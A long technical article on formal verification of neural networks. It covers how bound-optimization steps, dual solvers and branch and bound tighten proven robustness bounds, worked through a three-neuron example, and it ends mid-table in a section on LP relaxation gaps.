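# How long to optimize a bound when verifying a neural network

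## How optimization steps tighten a proven bound

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. The best-studied requirement is robustness, which means that an image classifier should keep its label when every pixel may shift by a small amount. Testing can't prove this, because the region contains far more images than anyone can try, and a search that finds no misclassified image may have missed one. A verifier instead computes a proven lower bound on the network's output, and if that bound is positive, the requirement holds.

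Many verifiers start from a crude bound and improve it in small steps. Each step takes about as much computation as the one before and usually improves the bound less. How many steps are worth taking depends on how far the bound still is from the value needed for a proof, and on how much of that gap optimization can close at all. A network with three neurons illustrates both.

### The verification problem

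Each hidden neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias), and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The final layer of a classifier gives one score per class. To prove that no allowed change to the input makes the network classify a cat as a dog, one subtracts the dog score from the cat score and shows that this difference, called the margin, is positive over the whole input region.

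Subtraction is linear, so a verifier can fold it into the last layer and work with a network f that has a single output. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) explains that any property that combines linear inequalities on the outputs fits this form. The exact value is the smallest value of f over the region. A verifier that proves a positive lower bound on it has verified the instance, meaning one network, one region and one property.

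Finding the exact value is NP-hard and can be slow even for small networks. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) notes that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons with five inputs and five outputs.

The three-neuron example has one input x between −1 and 1. The hidden neurons receive x, −x and x + 0.5, the output weights are 1, 1 and −1, and the output bias is b:

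f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) + b

The first two terms add up to |x|. When b = 1, the margin is 0.5 for x between 0 and 1 and larger for x below 0, so its minimum is exactly 0.5 and the property holds. You can see this by drawing the graph, but a network with thousands of neurons has too many cases to draw, because each ReLU can be on or off and the number of combinations doubles with every neuron.

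### The triangle relaxation

To avoid checking every combination, a verifier first computes intermediate bounds, which are a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input of each hidden neuron. In the example, they are [−1, 1] for the first two neurons and [−0.5, 1.5] for the third. If l is at least zero, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and if u is at most zero, it outputs zero. Both cases are linear. A neuron is unstable if l is below zero and u is above zero, as is the case for all three neurons here.

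Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced each unstable ReLU by three linear inequalities between its input z and its output y:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together they enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The two lower edges are the graph of the ReLU, and the upper edge is the straight line between its endpoints. The triangle contains every input-output pair the neuron can produce, along with many it can't. A simpler set of constraints that contains all the real behaviours is called a relaxation. The minimum over a relaxation cannot exceed the exact value, because the relaxation still includes the true worst input.

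Minimizing the margin under these inequalities is a linear program, and its optimum is the LP value. For the third neuron the upper edge is 0.75(x + 1). Its output weight is negative, so the minimization puts its output on that edge and the outputs of the other two neurons on their lower edges. The program therefore minimizes |x| − 0.75(x + 1) + 1, which is lowest at x = 0 and equals 0.25 there. The shortfall arises because the third neuron receives 0.5 at x = 0 and actually outputs 0.5, but the triangle allows 0.75.

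An LP value of 0.25 would verify the instance because it is positive. But Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, judged it intractable to solve such a program with standard methods for every example and every wrong class, since it has a variable for each neuron.

### CROWN, or zero optimization steps

Bound propagation does not need a solver. It keeps the upper edge of the triangle and replaces the two lower edges with a single line through the origin, which gives y ≥ az, where the slope a can be any number between 0 and 1. Each ReLU then lies between two straight lines, so the bound can be computed by substitution.

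CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, does the substitution backwards from the output. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. CROWN replaces each output with the neuron's lower line if its weight is positive and with the upper line if its weight is negative. The result is a linear function of that layer's inputs that never exceeds the margin. Multiplying by the layer's weights turns it into a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and CROWN repeats the procedure until the function depends only on the network's input. The minimum of such a function over a box has a closed formula.

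The example has a single hidden layer, so one substitution finishes the job. With slopes a₁ and a₂ for the first two neurons and b = 1,

f(x) ≥ a₁x − a₂x − 0.75(x + 1) + 1 = (a₁ − a₂ − 0.75)x + 0.25

and the smallest value of the right-hand side for x between −1 and 1 is

B = 0.25 − |a₁ − a₂ − 0.75|

The slope of the third neuron does not appear, because its negative weight selects the upper line.

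CROWN uses a rule of thumb that sets each slope to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. In the example, both slopes are 1 and B = −0.5, so the bound doesn't prove the property, even though it is true. The rule chooses each neuron's slope separately, without considering how the neurons combine in the margin. Here the two lower lines, x and −x, cancel, so the bound loses the |x| that keeps the margin up.

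The choice of slope matters a good deal even before optimization. Zhang and colleagues compared their rule with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their rule certified images against pixel changes of up to 0.00169 on average, 26% more than Fast-Lin's 0.00134. The average time rose from 9.0 to 16.7 seconds.

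The verifier computes intermediate bounds with the same procedure, treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output and bounding it from below and above, one layer after another. This takes many more bound computations than the single one for the margin, and De Palma and colleagues warn that they can easily become the bottleneck. Verifiers therefore commonly use bounds that are quick to compute inside the network and reserve heavier computation for the output.

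A CROWN pass computes a bound from one choice of slopes, usually not the best one. The parameterized version, α-CROWN, searches over the slopes for a tighter bound. LeCates and Wu (2026) report in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that α-CROWN underlies the two best tools in the past two editions of VNN-COMP, the competition for neural network verifiers.

### Why every choice of slopes gives a proof

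The bound is valid at every step of the search over slopes, because any slope a in [0, 1] keeps the lower line az at or below the ReLU. If z ≥ 0, then az ≤ z = ReLU(z) because a ≤ 1. If z < 0, then az ≤ 0 = ReLU(z) because a ≥ 0. The upper line stays at or above the ReLU between l and u, so the linear function that CROWN obtains stays at or below the margin on the whole region. This holds whether the slopes are a guess or come from an optimizer that was stopped early.

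Other verifiers adjust dual variables, and a general fact known as weak duality covers them. Collect all neuron values in a vector v. The verification problem is to minimize the margin g(v), where v must respect the intermediate bounds (write D for the set of such v) and the network's equations, h(v) = 0. Choose any multipliers λ, drop the equations, and charge for violating them instead:

d(λ) = minimum over v in D of g(v) + λ·h(v)

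Let v* be the true minimizer. It lies in D, so it is one of the candidates in this relaxed minimization, and it satisfies h(v*) = 0. Hence

d(λ) ≤ g(v*) + λ·0 = exact value

which is the whole proof. If a constraint is an inequality, q(v) ≤ 0, its multiplier must not be negative, because the extra term at v* then stays at or below zero. Multipliers that respect this condition are the admissible ones.

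Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, applied the argument directly to a network's equations. Their signs are reversed because they bound the largest violation of a property from above. They described the method as anytime, meaning that one can stop the computation at any point and still have a valid bound. The search over λ can be inexact, but the computed inner minimum over v must not exceed the true minimum. Dvijotham and colleagues could guarantee this because moving the equations into the objective splits the inner problem into small problems, where each neuron's value is either at one end of its interval or given by a one-dimensional formula.

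Slopes turn out to be dual variables under another name. The first neuron of the example has output weight 1 and two lower constraints, y₁ ≥ 0 and y₁ ≥ x. Give the first constraint the multiplier 1 − a₁ and the second a₁, and add them up:

y₁ = (1 − a₁)y₁ + a₁y₁ ≥ a₁x

The multipliers must be non-negative and sum to the output weight, which is equivalent to a₁ lying between 0 and 1. Wong and Kolter proved that, in general, the dual of the linear program has the form of a network run backwards, with one free number in [0, 1] for each unstable neuron, and that every setting of these numbers is admissible. They fixed each number at u/(u − l) and made a single pass.

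In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that, under mild conditions, the best dual variables give exactly the LP value. They also showed that starting from the original equations, as Dvijotham and colleagues did, leads to the same limit. So for given intermediate bounds, no method in this family can prove a tighter bound than the LP value, whichever variables it adjusts.

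### Taking the steps

Each optimization step moves the slopes along the gradient of the bound, then returns any slope that has left [0, 1] to the nearest end of the interval. In the example, both slopes start at 1, so the quantity between the bars, a₁ − a₂ − 0.75, is −0.75. Raising a₁ or lowering a₂ would raise the bound. With a step of 0.1, a₁ moves to 1.1 and is returned to 1, a₂ drops to 0.9, and the bound rises to −0.4.

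| Step | a₁ | a₂ | Bound (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The bound first becomes positive at step 6. It rises to 0.2, then alternates between 0.1 and 0.2 indefinitely, never reaching the LP value of 0.25, which requires a₁ − a₂ = 0.75. At step 8 the difference is 0.8, slightly too large, so the gradient changes sign. Neither slope is now stuck at the end of its interval, so both move by 0.1 and the difference falls to 0.6. The next step takes it back to 0.8. A fixed step keeps overshooting because the bound has a sharp peak, and its gradient is as steep just beside the peak as it is far away.

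For a yes-or-no question, the run should have ended at step 6, when the instance was verified. Neither the tighter bound of 0.2 at step 7 nor the LP value would change the answer. When the optimizer is bounding a neuron inside the network, improving the bound beyond zero is still useful because the tighter bound is used in the next relaxation.

A verifier should keep the best bound it has found, because a later step can give a worse one. If the output bias b is lowered to 0.85, every entry in the table falls by 0.15, so the bound is 0.05 at steps 7 and 8 and −0.05 at step 9. A verifier that runs nine steps and reports the last bound will leave undecided an instance that it had proved at step 7. The bound from every step is valid, so the verifier can report the largest, and keeping track of it takes one comparison per step.

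At b = 0.79, the best bound the fixed step size reaches is −0.01, which falls short even though the LP value of 0.04 shows that suitable slopes exist. Halving the step size to 0.05 after step 7 moves a₂ from 0.3 to 0.25 and raises the bound to exactly the LP value. The match is exact only because the example uses round numbers. In general, a shrinking step size brings the bound closer to the LP value without reaching it, at a rate that depends on the optimizer and its schedule.

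The starting slopes also affect how many steps are needed, and the initial bound is a poor predictor of that number. If both slopes start at 0.5, the Fast-Lin choice for these neurons, the initial bound with b = 1 is again −0.5. But both slopes can now move, and the bound rises by 0.2 per step at first and turns positive at step 3 instead of step 6.

In Luna, the tool that LeCates and Wu built, each optimization step runs the full CROWN analysis again and then computes gradients through it. An iteration budget (the number of steps allowed for one bound) of 20 therefore takes more than 20 times the computation of a single pass. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced slope optimization into this kind of verifier in *Fast and Complete*, and estimated that on graphics processors it can still be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program.

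### Rounding

In exact arithmetic, the bound at step 5 is zero. A computer that stores numbers in binary cannot represent 0.1 exactly, so the bound it computes may be slightly above or below zero, and a program that checks only the sign could stop one step early. That would do no harm here because the instance is true anyway. But the proofs above concern real numbers, while verifiers calculate with floating-point numbers. LeCates and Wu say that Luna's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold "modulo floating-point rounding".

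*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented an efficient way to find inputs on which floating-point error made two verifiers wrong. GPUPoly, the verifier in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), avoids such errors by storing every coefficient as a small interval and always rounding outwards, which doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of arithmetic operations. A verifier that does this can run fewer optimization steps in the same time.

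Outward rounding protects the calculation of the bound from rounding error, but the bound may still not hold for the network as it runs on a particular machine. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) demonstrated this in *No Soundness in the Real World* using sums such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, where the 1 is lost. They used such sums as hidden switches in a classifier of handwritten digits, which was then right on 98.11% of test images at one precision and 0.11% at the other. They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on these altered networks. No configuration detected the precision switch or the hardest of the switches that respond to the order of summation.

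An attacker built these networks on purpose, so we can infer little from them about how often rounding invalidates an ordinary proof. They do show that a safety margin on the bound is not a complete remedy. Optimizing until the bound exceeds a small tolerance protects against small rounding errors, but not against a network that amplifies such an error into a different answer.

### Two gaps, and only one of them shrinks

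The distance between the exact value and the current bound is the sum of two gaps. The optimization gap is the LP value minus the current bound, and the relaxation gap is the exact value minus the LP value. More iterations on the same relaxation can shrink only the optimization gap. At b = 1, the example starts with an optimization gap of 0.75 and a relaxation gap of 0.25. By step 7, the optimization gap has fallen to 0.05 and the relaxation gap is still 0.25.

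With b = 0.7, the exact value is 0.2, so the property still holds, but the LP value is −0.05. The fixed step gets to −0.1 and even a perfect optimizer gets only to −0.05, so no number of iterations can verify the instance.

| b | Exact value | LP value | Best bound with step 0.1 | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Six steps |
| 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Seven steps, keeping the best bound |
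| 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.04 | −0.01 | A shrinking step |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.10 | A tighter relaxation or a split |

The last two rows show why it is hard to decide when to stop. Both runs gain 0.1 per step and flatten out below zero, and their curves have exactly the same shape, but continuing with a smaller step is worthwhile in only one of them. Neither the LP value nor the exact value is available in the middle of such a run, so the verifier cannot determine which case it is in.

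The best bound that optimizing the slopes can reach depends on the intermediate bounds. Suppose a cruder method had given the third neuron the interval [−1, 2] instead of [−0.5, 1.5]. The upper edge of its triangle becomes (2/3)x + 1, and at b = 1 the LP value drops from 0.25 to 0. The exact value is still 0.5, so the relaxation gap has doubled, and no choice of slopes can prove the property any more. In this example the true intervals are trivial to find because the neurons connect directly to the input. Deeper in a network, the intermediate bounds also come from relaxations, and loose bounds in early layers make the later ones looser still.

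Ehlers described the remedy in 2017. The linear program is used to minimize and maximize the input of every neuron, the results give a tighter program, and the process is repeated as often as it helps. Salman and colleagues accordingly distinguished two linear-programming bounds, both of which are "the LP value" but for different intermediate bounds. LP-LAST solves the program exactly only for the output and takes quickly computed intermediate bounds as given, while LP-ALL first solves a program for every neuron.

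The distinction also explains how a bound from slope optimization could soon rise above the LP value in a plot by Xu and colleagues, a seemingly impossible result. Their optimizer recomputed the intermediate bounds from the slopes at every step, which tightened the relaxation, whereas the linear program kept the initial intermediate bounds. When they built a new program from the improved intermediate bounds, its value was again slightly above the optimized bound. An optimization gap is therefore meaningful only for a fixed set of intermediate bounds.

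### Splitting the problem

When the relaxation gap stands in the way, a verifier can cut the problem into pieces that relax better. For b = 0.7, split on the third neuron: consider the inputs for which x + 0.5 is at least zero separately from those for which it is negative. In the first piece the neuron passes its input through, no triangle is necessary, and the bound becomes

(a₁ − a₂ − 1)x + 0.2

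at its lowest over the region. With both slopes at 1 that gives −0.8. Steps of 0.1 make it positive at step 9, and at step 10 it reaches 0.2. In the second piece the neuron outputs zero and the starting slopes give 0.7 without a single step. Every input belongs to one of the two pieces, so the smaller bound, 0.2, holds for the whole region. It equals the exact value. One split and nine steps have verified an instance that no number of steps could verify on its own.

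Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. In the general scheme De Palma and colleagues describe, the verifier computes a lower bound for the whole problem and looks for inputs with a low margin, since any input's margin is an upper bound on the exact minimum margin. If the lower bound is negative and the verifier has found no counterexample, it splits the problem and bounds each part. It discards the parts with a positive lower bound and splits the rest further. The search ends when no parts remain, which proves the property, or when the verifier finds an input that violates it.

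Splitting on ReLUs produces a finite number of parts, because a network in which every ReLU has a fixed state is linear. But Xu and colleagues found that bound propagation alone does not guarantee an answer. It fixes the state of a split neuron but does not enforce the condition that this state imposes on the input, so it may keep bounding a part that contains no inputs, such as one where two splits contradict each other. Their verifier occasionally calls a linear-programming solver to detect these empty parts.

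Inside branch and bound, the iteration budget applies to every part. On the hardest group of properties for their smallest CIFAR-10 network, Xu and colleagues' verifier went through nearly 97,000 branches on average, and 13% of the properties were still undecided after an hour. In such a search, one extra step per bound adds tens of thousands of steps. But too few steps can leave a part undecided when a tighter bound would have closed it, and each undecided part then splits into two more.

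## Dual solvers compared with an LP solver at equal runtime

In the three-neuron example, seven steps brought the bound to within 0.05 of the LP value. On a network with thousands of neurons, finding the LP value takes a lot of computation, but a commercial solver such as Gurobi can still do it. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) gave several dual solvers the same average time on CIFAR-10 images and measured how far each bound remained from Gurobi's optimum. In 2021, De Palma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a better starting point.

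### Two duals with the same optimum

The first dual comes from Dvijotham and colleagues. It has two multipliers for each hidden neuron: μ penalizes violations of the equation that computes the neuron's input z from the previous layer, and λ penalizes violations of y = ReLU(z). The inner minimization is over z and y separately, each within its own interval. Minimizing over z takes three evaluations, at l, 0 and u, because the objective is linear on either side of zero.

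Minimizing over z and y separately can give values that contradict each other. The first neuron of the example has the interval [−1, 1] and output weight 1. With μ = −0.5 and λ = 0, its contribution to the bound is the minimum of −0.5z, which is −0.5 at z = 1, plus the minimum of y, which is 0 at y = 0. A ReLU that receives 1 outputs 1, not 0, so the bound is lower than it needs to be.

Lagrangian decomposition, the second dual, excludes such pairs. It starts from the linear program and makes two copies of each hidden neuron's input. The copy z_A is the value that the previous layer supplies, and z_B is the value that the ReLU receives. A single multiplier ρ per neuron charges for the difference:

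q(ρ) = minimum of margin + Σ ρ·(z_B − z_A)

Here the point (z_B, y), where y is the output, must lie in the neuron's triangle. For the first neuron with ρ = −0.5, we minimize −0.5z_B + y. A linear function on a triangle is lowest at a corner, and the corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1) give 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The neuron therefore contributes 0 instead of −0.5, which raises the whole bound by 0.5.

Bunel and colleagues proved that this holds for every ReLU network. If ρ = μ, the decomposition bound is at least as tight as the older one, whatever λ is. The key step, as in the example, is that two separate minimums never add up to more than the minimum of the sum. De Palma and colleagues added that the two bounds are equal at one particular value of λ, which the network's weights and μ determine. For the first neuron of the example, that value is −1. Decomposition therefore searches a smaller set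 of multipliers that still contains the best ones. The network in their experiments has 6,244 hidden neurons, so the search has 6,244 variables instead of 12,488.

Both duals equal the LP value at their optimum, so the choice between them would affect only the running time if a verifier could run them to convergence. The choice affects the bound when the run stops early.

### One supergradient step

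The bound q has kinks wherever two corners tie, so it does not have a gradient everywhere. The solvers use a supergradient, which plays the same role for concave functions with kinks. To find one, the solver carries out the inner minimization and keeps the minimizing values z_A* and z_B*. Their difference is the supergradient, and the update is

ρₜ₊₁ = ρₜ + αₜ(z_B* − z_A*)

where αₜ is the step size.

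In the example with b = 1, suppose the multipliers are −0.5, −0.5 and 0.75, which correspond to slopes of 0.5 for the first two neurons and to the upper edge of the triangle for the third. The bound is −0.5. The input-dependent part of the objective, −0.75x, is lowest at x = 1, where the first layer outputs 1, −1 and 1.5. The triangle corners that minimize the objective have inputs 0, 0 and 1.5 (for the third neuron, the corner at −0.5 gives the same value). The two copies are equal for the third neuron and differ by −1 and 1 for the first and second. A step of 0.1 changes the multipliers to −0.6, −0.4 and 0.75 and raises the bound to −0.3. Slope optimization improves the bound by the same amount from the same starting point.

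On a real network, computing z_A is an ordinary forward pass, and computing the costs of the corners is like the backward pass in training, so the solver can use standard deep-learning software, including its fast convolution routines. It can also compute many bounds in one batch. Bunel and colleagues could solve several hundred linear programs at once on one graphics processor.

### Why the gains shrink

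For a fixed choice of network input and triangle corners, the quantity inside the minimum is a linear function of the multipliers. The bound q is the minimum of a huge but finite number of these functions, so it is concave and piecewise linear. Its graph is made of flat facets, and every local maximum is a global maximum. Far from the maximum, a step usually stays on one facet and raises the bound at a rate set by that facet's slope. Closer to the maximum, steps start to cross from one facet to another, and part of each step undoes an earlier one.

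The dual is a convex problem only when it is written in the right variables. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that Wong and Kolter's version, which runs the network backwards with one free number per neuron, is not convex. This is because the slopes of successive layers multiply each other in a network with several hidden layers. The guarantee below therefore covers the two duals above but does not automatically cover slope optimization.

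Let ρ* be the best multipliers, q* the LP value they give, R the distance from the starting point to ρ*, and G an upper limit on the length of the supergradients. Because q is concave, the supergradient always points at least partly towards ρ*, and more strongly when the gap is large. Expanding the squared distance to ρ* after a step of size α gives

‖ρₜ₊₁ − ρ*‖² ≤ ‖ρₜ − ρ*‖² − 2α(q* − q(ρₜ)) + α²G²

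The middle term is progress, in proportion to the current gap, and the last is the cost of overshooting. Add this up over T steps and use the fact that a squared distance can't be negative:

smallest gap so far ≤ R²/(2αT) + αG²/2

More steps shrink the first term but don't change the second, so a constant step size stalls. In the slope example, α was 0.1 and G² was 2, so the second term allows a permanent gap of up to 0.1. The run stalled at a gap of 0.05.

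If T is known in advance, the best constant step size is R/(G√T), and the guaranteed gap becomes RG/√T. Halving that gap takes four times as many steps, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

This rate is a worst case for the plain update and wasn't fitted to measurements. A piecewise linear hill has a sharp top, so a well-chosen sequence of shrinking steps can converge much faster. The solvers in the experiments also used a different update rule, to which the derivation doesn't apply. De Palma and colleagues say that the improvement per iteration falls as the solver nears the optimum, "both in theory and in practice", but they fit no rate to it and compare solvers at only three time budgets. The square-root rule is a reason to expect diminishing returns, but we can't use it to predict how much another 500 iterations would improve the bound on a particular network.

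### Choosing the step size

Both supergradient solvers in the experiments used Adam, a common optimizer for training neural networks. Adam rescales each multiplier's step using running averages of its supergradient and squared supergradient, so each multiplier moves by an amount close to the step size whether its supergradient is large or small. The step size fell linearly from 0.01 to 0.0001 over the run.

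Bunel and colleagues also tried a constant step size and one proportional to 1/t, where t is the iteration number. They report that both did worse, but give no figures. The theory for the plain update suggests that the constant step did worse because it keeps overshooting, and the 1/t schedule because its steps shrink so fast that the multipliers hardly move. Its steps add up to about 5.2 times the first one after 100 iterations, and to only 7.5 times after 1,000. With the linear schedule, the step size stays above 0.005 for half of the run, and the small steps come at the end.

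A linear step-size schedule has a drawback if the solver is interrupted. If a run planned for 1,000 iterations stops at 500, its bound is valid, but the step size is still about 0.005. A run planned for 500 iterations would have reduced the step size to 0.0001 by then and would probably have settled closer to the optimum. The published pseudocode also returns the bound from the last iteration rather than the best one found, which is a small risk when the final steps are tiny and a larger one after an interruption.

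The proximal solver, which works on the decomposition dual, avoids part of the problem. It discourages large changes to the multipliers, and this turns out to be equivalent to adding a penalty on disagreement, ‖z_B − z_A‖²/(2η), to the inner problem. The penalty makes the problem smoother, but the best corner is no longer the answer, since the minimum may lie in the interior of a triangle. The solver approaches it with the Frank–Wolfe method, one layer at a time:

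1. Replace the objective by its linear approximation at the current values and find the best corners, with the same computation that yields a supergradient.
2. Move the current values a fraction γ of the way towards those corners. Along this line the objective is a parabola, so a formula gives the best γ between 0 and 1.
3. After two passes over all the layers, update the multipliers by ρ ← ρ + (z_B − z_A)/η.

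A supergradient solver can't choose its step in this way because, as Bunel and colleagues note, moving along a supergradient need not improve the bound. The formula covers only the inner steps, so the user still has to choose η. In these experiments η rose linearly from 10 to 500, so the outer step size, 1/η, fell from 0.1 to 0.002. The experiments also used momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Two passes do not solve the inner problem exactly, but this does not invalidate the proof, because the solver finishes by evaluating q at the final multipliers, which is exact apart from rounding.

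### Equal time, unequal iterations

The test network has two convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 100 neurons and ten outputs. It was trained on adversarial examples with pixel changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range, and the bounds were computed for changes of up to 12/255. Each image requires nine bounds, one for each wrong class.

In this test, both papers compute upper bounds on the margin. Maximizing the margin is the same as minimizing its negative, so the solvers only need to flip the signs of the last layer. The LP optimum is the lowest upper bound that the relaxation allows, and each solver's bound decreases towards it. The gap is the solver's bound minus the LP optimum, so a smaller gap is better, as it is for lower bounds. A negative upper bound means that the wrong class scores higher than the correct one, so the network is vulnerable, but a positive upper bound proves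 nothing about robustness. The experiment therefore measures optimization gaps and doesn't count verified instances.

The time per iteration differs between solvers. It is shortest on the older dual, which the papers label DSG+ when they optimize it with Adam, because the inner problem only requires choosing values within intervals. The decomposition dual has to handle inputs and outputs jointly, and the proximal solver adds its two passes and the formula for γ. Comparing the solvers at the same number of iterations would have favoured the slower ones, so the papers use iteration counts whose ratio was adjusted on a subset of the images until the average times matched. They give a full set of these counts for their branch-and-bound runs, where 100 proximal iterations took roughly as long as 160 supergradient iterations on the decomposition dual or 260 iterations of DSG+.

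Every solver used the same intermediate bounds, computed beforehand, so the runtimes include only the time spent bounding the output. For each layer, the 2020 experiments used the better of the bounds from interval arithmetic and Wong and Kolter's method, and the dual solvers started from the multipliers of Wong and Kolter's method. The 2021 experiments replaced interval arithmetic with CROWN and also took the starting multipliers from CROWN. Because the intermediate bounds differ, the LP values do too, so the gaps in the two papers can't be compared directly.

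Within each paper, the comparison between dual solvers is well controlled. The solvers ran in the same software on a single graphics processor. Their settings were tuned on a small subset of test images, and the same step sizes were best for both supergradient solvers, so better tuning of one does not explain a difference in their bounds.

### How close the bounds came

Both papers plot the distribution of the gaps over images and give no table of averages. The plots show which solver comes closer to the LP optimum, but they don't give figures such as the percentage of the gap that remains after a given number of iterations.

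Among the methods without optimization, interval arithmetic was fastest, but its bounds were consistently very loose. Wong and Kolter's method and CROWN each take one backward pass per bound, but CROWN's bounds were much tighter on average. Starting from CROWN, the first few iterations of any of the dual solvers helped mainly by eliminating its loosest bounds. De Palma and colleagues tested three time budgets, and the larger ones gave significantly better average bounds.

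At equal runtime, supergradient steps on the decomposition dual gave consistently tighter bounds than DSG+, even though DSG+ completed more iterations. The theorem suggests this result but does not guarantee it, because it compares the duals at the same multipliers, and separate runs reach different ones.

To separate the effect of the final evaluation from that of the search, another experiment ran DSG+ as usual and then evaluated the decomposition bound at its final μ. This one extra evaluation gave a strictly tighter bound for most of the results, but searching on the decomposition dual from the start was still better in the vast majority of cases.

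The proximal solver gave tighter bounds than the supergradient solver on average. Its results also varied more, with more images at the tight end. This average advantage does not guarantee that it will give the tighter bound when verifying a single image.

The older dual was harder to optimize on a second network, which was trained without adversarial examples. Even with smaller pixel changes, of up to 5/255, DSG+ returned rather loose bounds on some properties after 1,040 iterations. Decomposition had a larger advantage than on the first network. The proximal solver again had the tightest bounds, but Bunel and colleagues caution that it also took longer in this test, which may account for part of its lead. A number of iterations that is ample for one network can be far too small for another of the same size, because training changes how hard the dual is to optimize.

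De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) write in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* that both duals come very close to the LP optimum in a fraction of the time an off-the-shelf solver needs. They then turned to a tighter relaxation to shrink the relaxation gap.

### A thousand times the cost of CROWN

The dual solvers took roughly 1,000 times as long as CROWN, mostly because they make hundreds of forward and backward passes, while CROWN needs only one backward pass.

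Each solver ran its full number of iterations on every image, so the factor of a thousand reflects a fixed number of iterations, not the time needed to reach a decision. A verifier that starts from CROWN's multipliers and stops at the first positive bound would take less time on easy instances and run every iteration on those it fails to prove.

De Palma and colleagues concede that the runtime may look disproportionate, but defend it with results from branch and bound. On a network of the same size, branch and bound with the better of the CROWN and Wong–Kolter bounds left 84% of properties undecided after an hour, compared with 10% with the proximal solver.

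### Why stopping Gurobi early did not help

Gurobi always found the LP optimum, but it was extremely slow, even though it reused the solution for one wrong class as the starting point for the next. It was therefore also tested with a time limit, which stopped it at the end of the first iteration that ran past the time needed for 400 proximal iterations. The limit made the bounds much worse and hardly reduced the running time.

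The reason is that Gurobi used the dual simplex method here, which moves from one corner of the set of admissible multipliers to a neighbouring corner. Every corner gives a valid bound, so the method can be interrupted, unlike many linear-programming methods that give a valid bound only at the optimum. But each move requires solving a system of linear equations and changes only a small part of the solution, whereas one supergradient step can adjust thousands of multipliers at once. The simplex method therefore made too few moves within the time limit to get close to the optimum. It can stop only between moves, so long moves also make it overrun the limit.

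An anytime solver can therefore still be of little use under a short deadline. In practice, its usefulness depends on how quickly the bound improves early in the run and how closely spaced its possible stopping points are.

The size of the difference also reflects the hardware, since the dual solvers ran on an Nvidia Titan V GPU and Gurobi ran on four CPU cores. Bunel and colleagues acknowledged that this might seem unfair, but argued that a large part of their methods' benefit is that they suit parallel hardware.

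That argument has weakened since 2020, because general-purpose linear-programming solvers can now run on GPUs too. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes PDLP, a family of solvers that replace simplex moves with gradient-like steps on the original variables and the multipliers together. *cuPDLPx* (2025) is a faster successor, and *H-PDLP* (2026) reports performance competitive with the CPU and GPU solvers in its benchmarks, falling short mainly at strict accuracy settings. Strict accuracy matters less when verification only requires a bound above zero, provided the verifier computes a valid dual bound from the approximate multipliers. But H-PDLP's benchmarks are general collections of linear programs, so they do not show how such a solver would compare with the decomposition methods on a neural network.

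## What remains after a bound has converged

Dual solvers approach the LP value much faster than Gurobi does, but the LP value may be far below the exact value. To measure this gap, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs to optimality on many networks and compared the results with a quick bound, an attack and an exact solver. The comparison shows how much a perfect optimizer could improve the bound.

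### Solving every program to optimality

The quick bound, LP-GREEDY, is Wong and Kolter's single pass. LP-LAST solves exactly for the output alone, so it gives the tightest bound an optimizer can reach while keeping the intermediate bounds from that pass. The LP-ALL results also include the benefit of tighter intermediate bounds.

Two other methods show where the exact value lies. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that follows the gradient to search for a misclassified input, so it can disprove robustness but not prove it. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) represents the on/off state of each ReLU with a binary variable and gives the exact answer if it finishes. Salman and colleagues gave it a one-hour time limit.

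LP-ALL needs roughly one program per neuron for each image. With 10,000 neurons and ten seconds per program, ten images take about 11 days. The whole study required around 100 million programs and more than 22 years of CPU time, spread over a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

### How many more images the LP verified

The first experiment used the MNIST test set of handwritten digits and small fully connected networks. The table below covers a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained normally, on adversarial examples, or with Wong and Kolter's method, which trains the network to have good provable bounds. Each percentage is the share of images that a verification method fails to verify, including those the network misclassifies.

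| Training | Allowed pixel change | LP-GREEDY | LP-ALL | Exact value | Share of gap closed |
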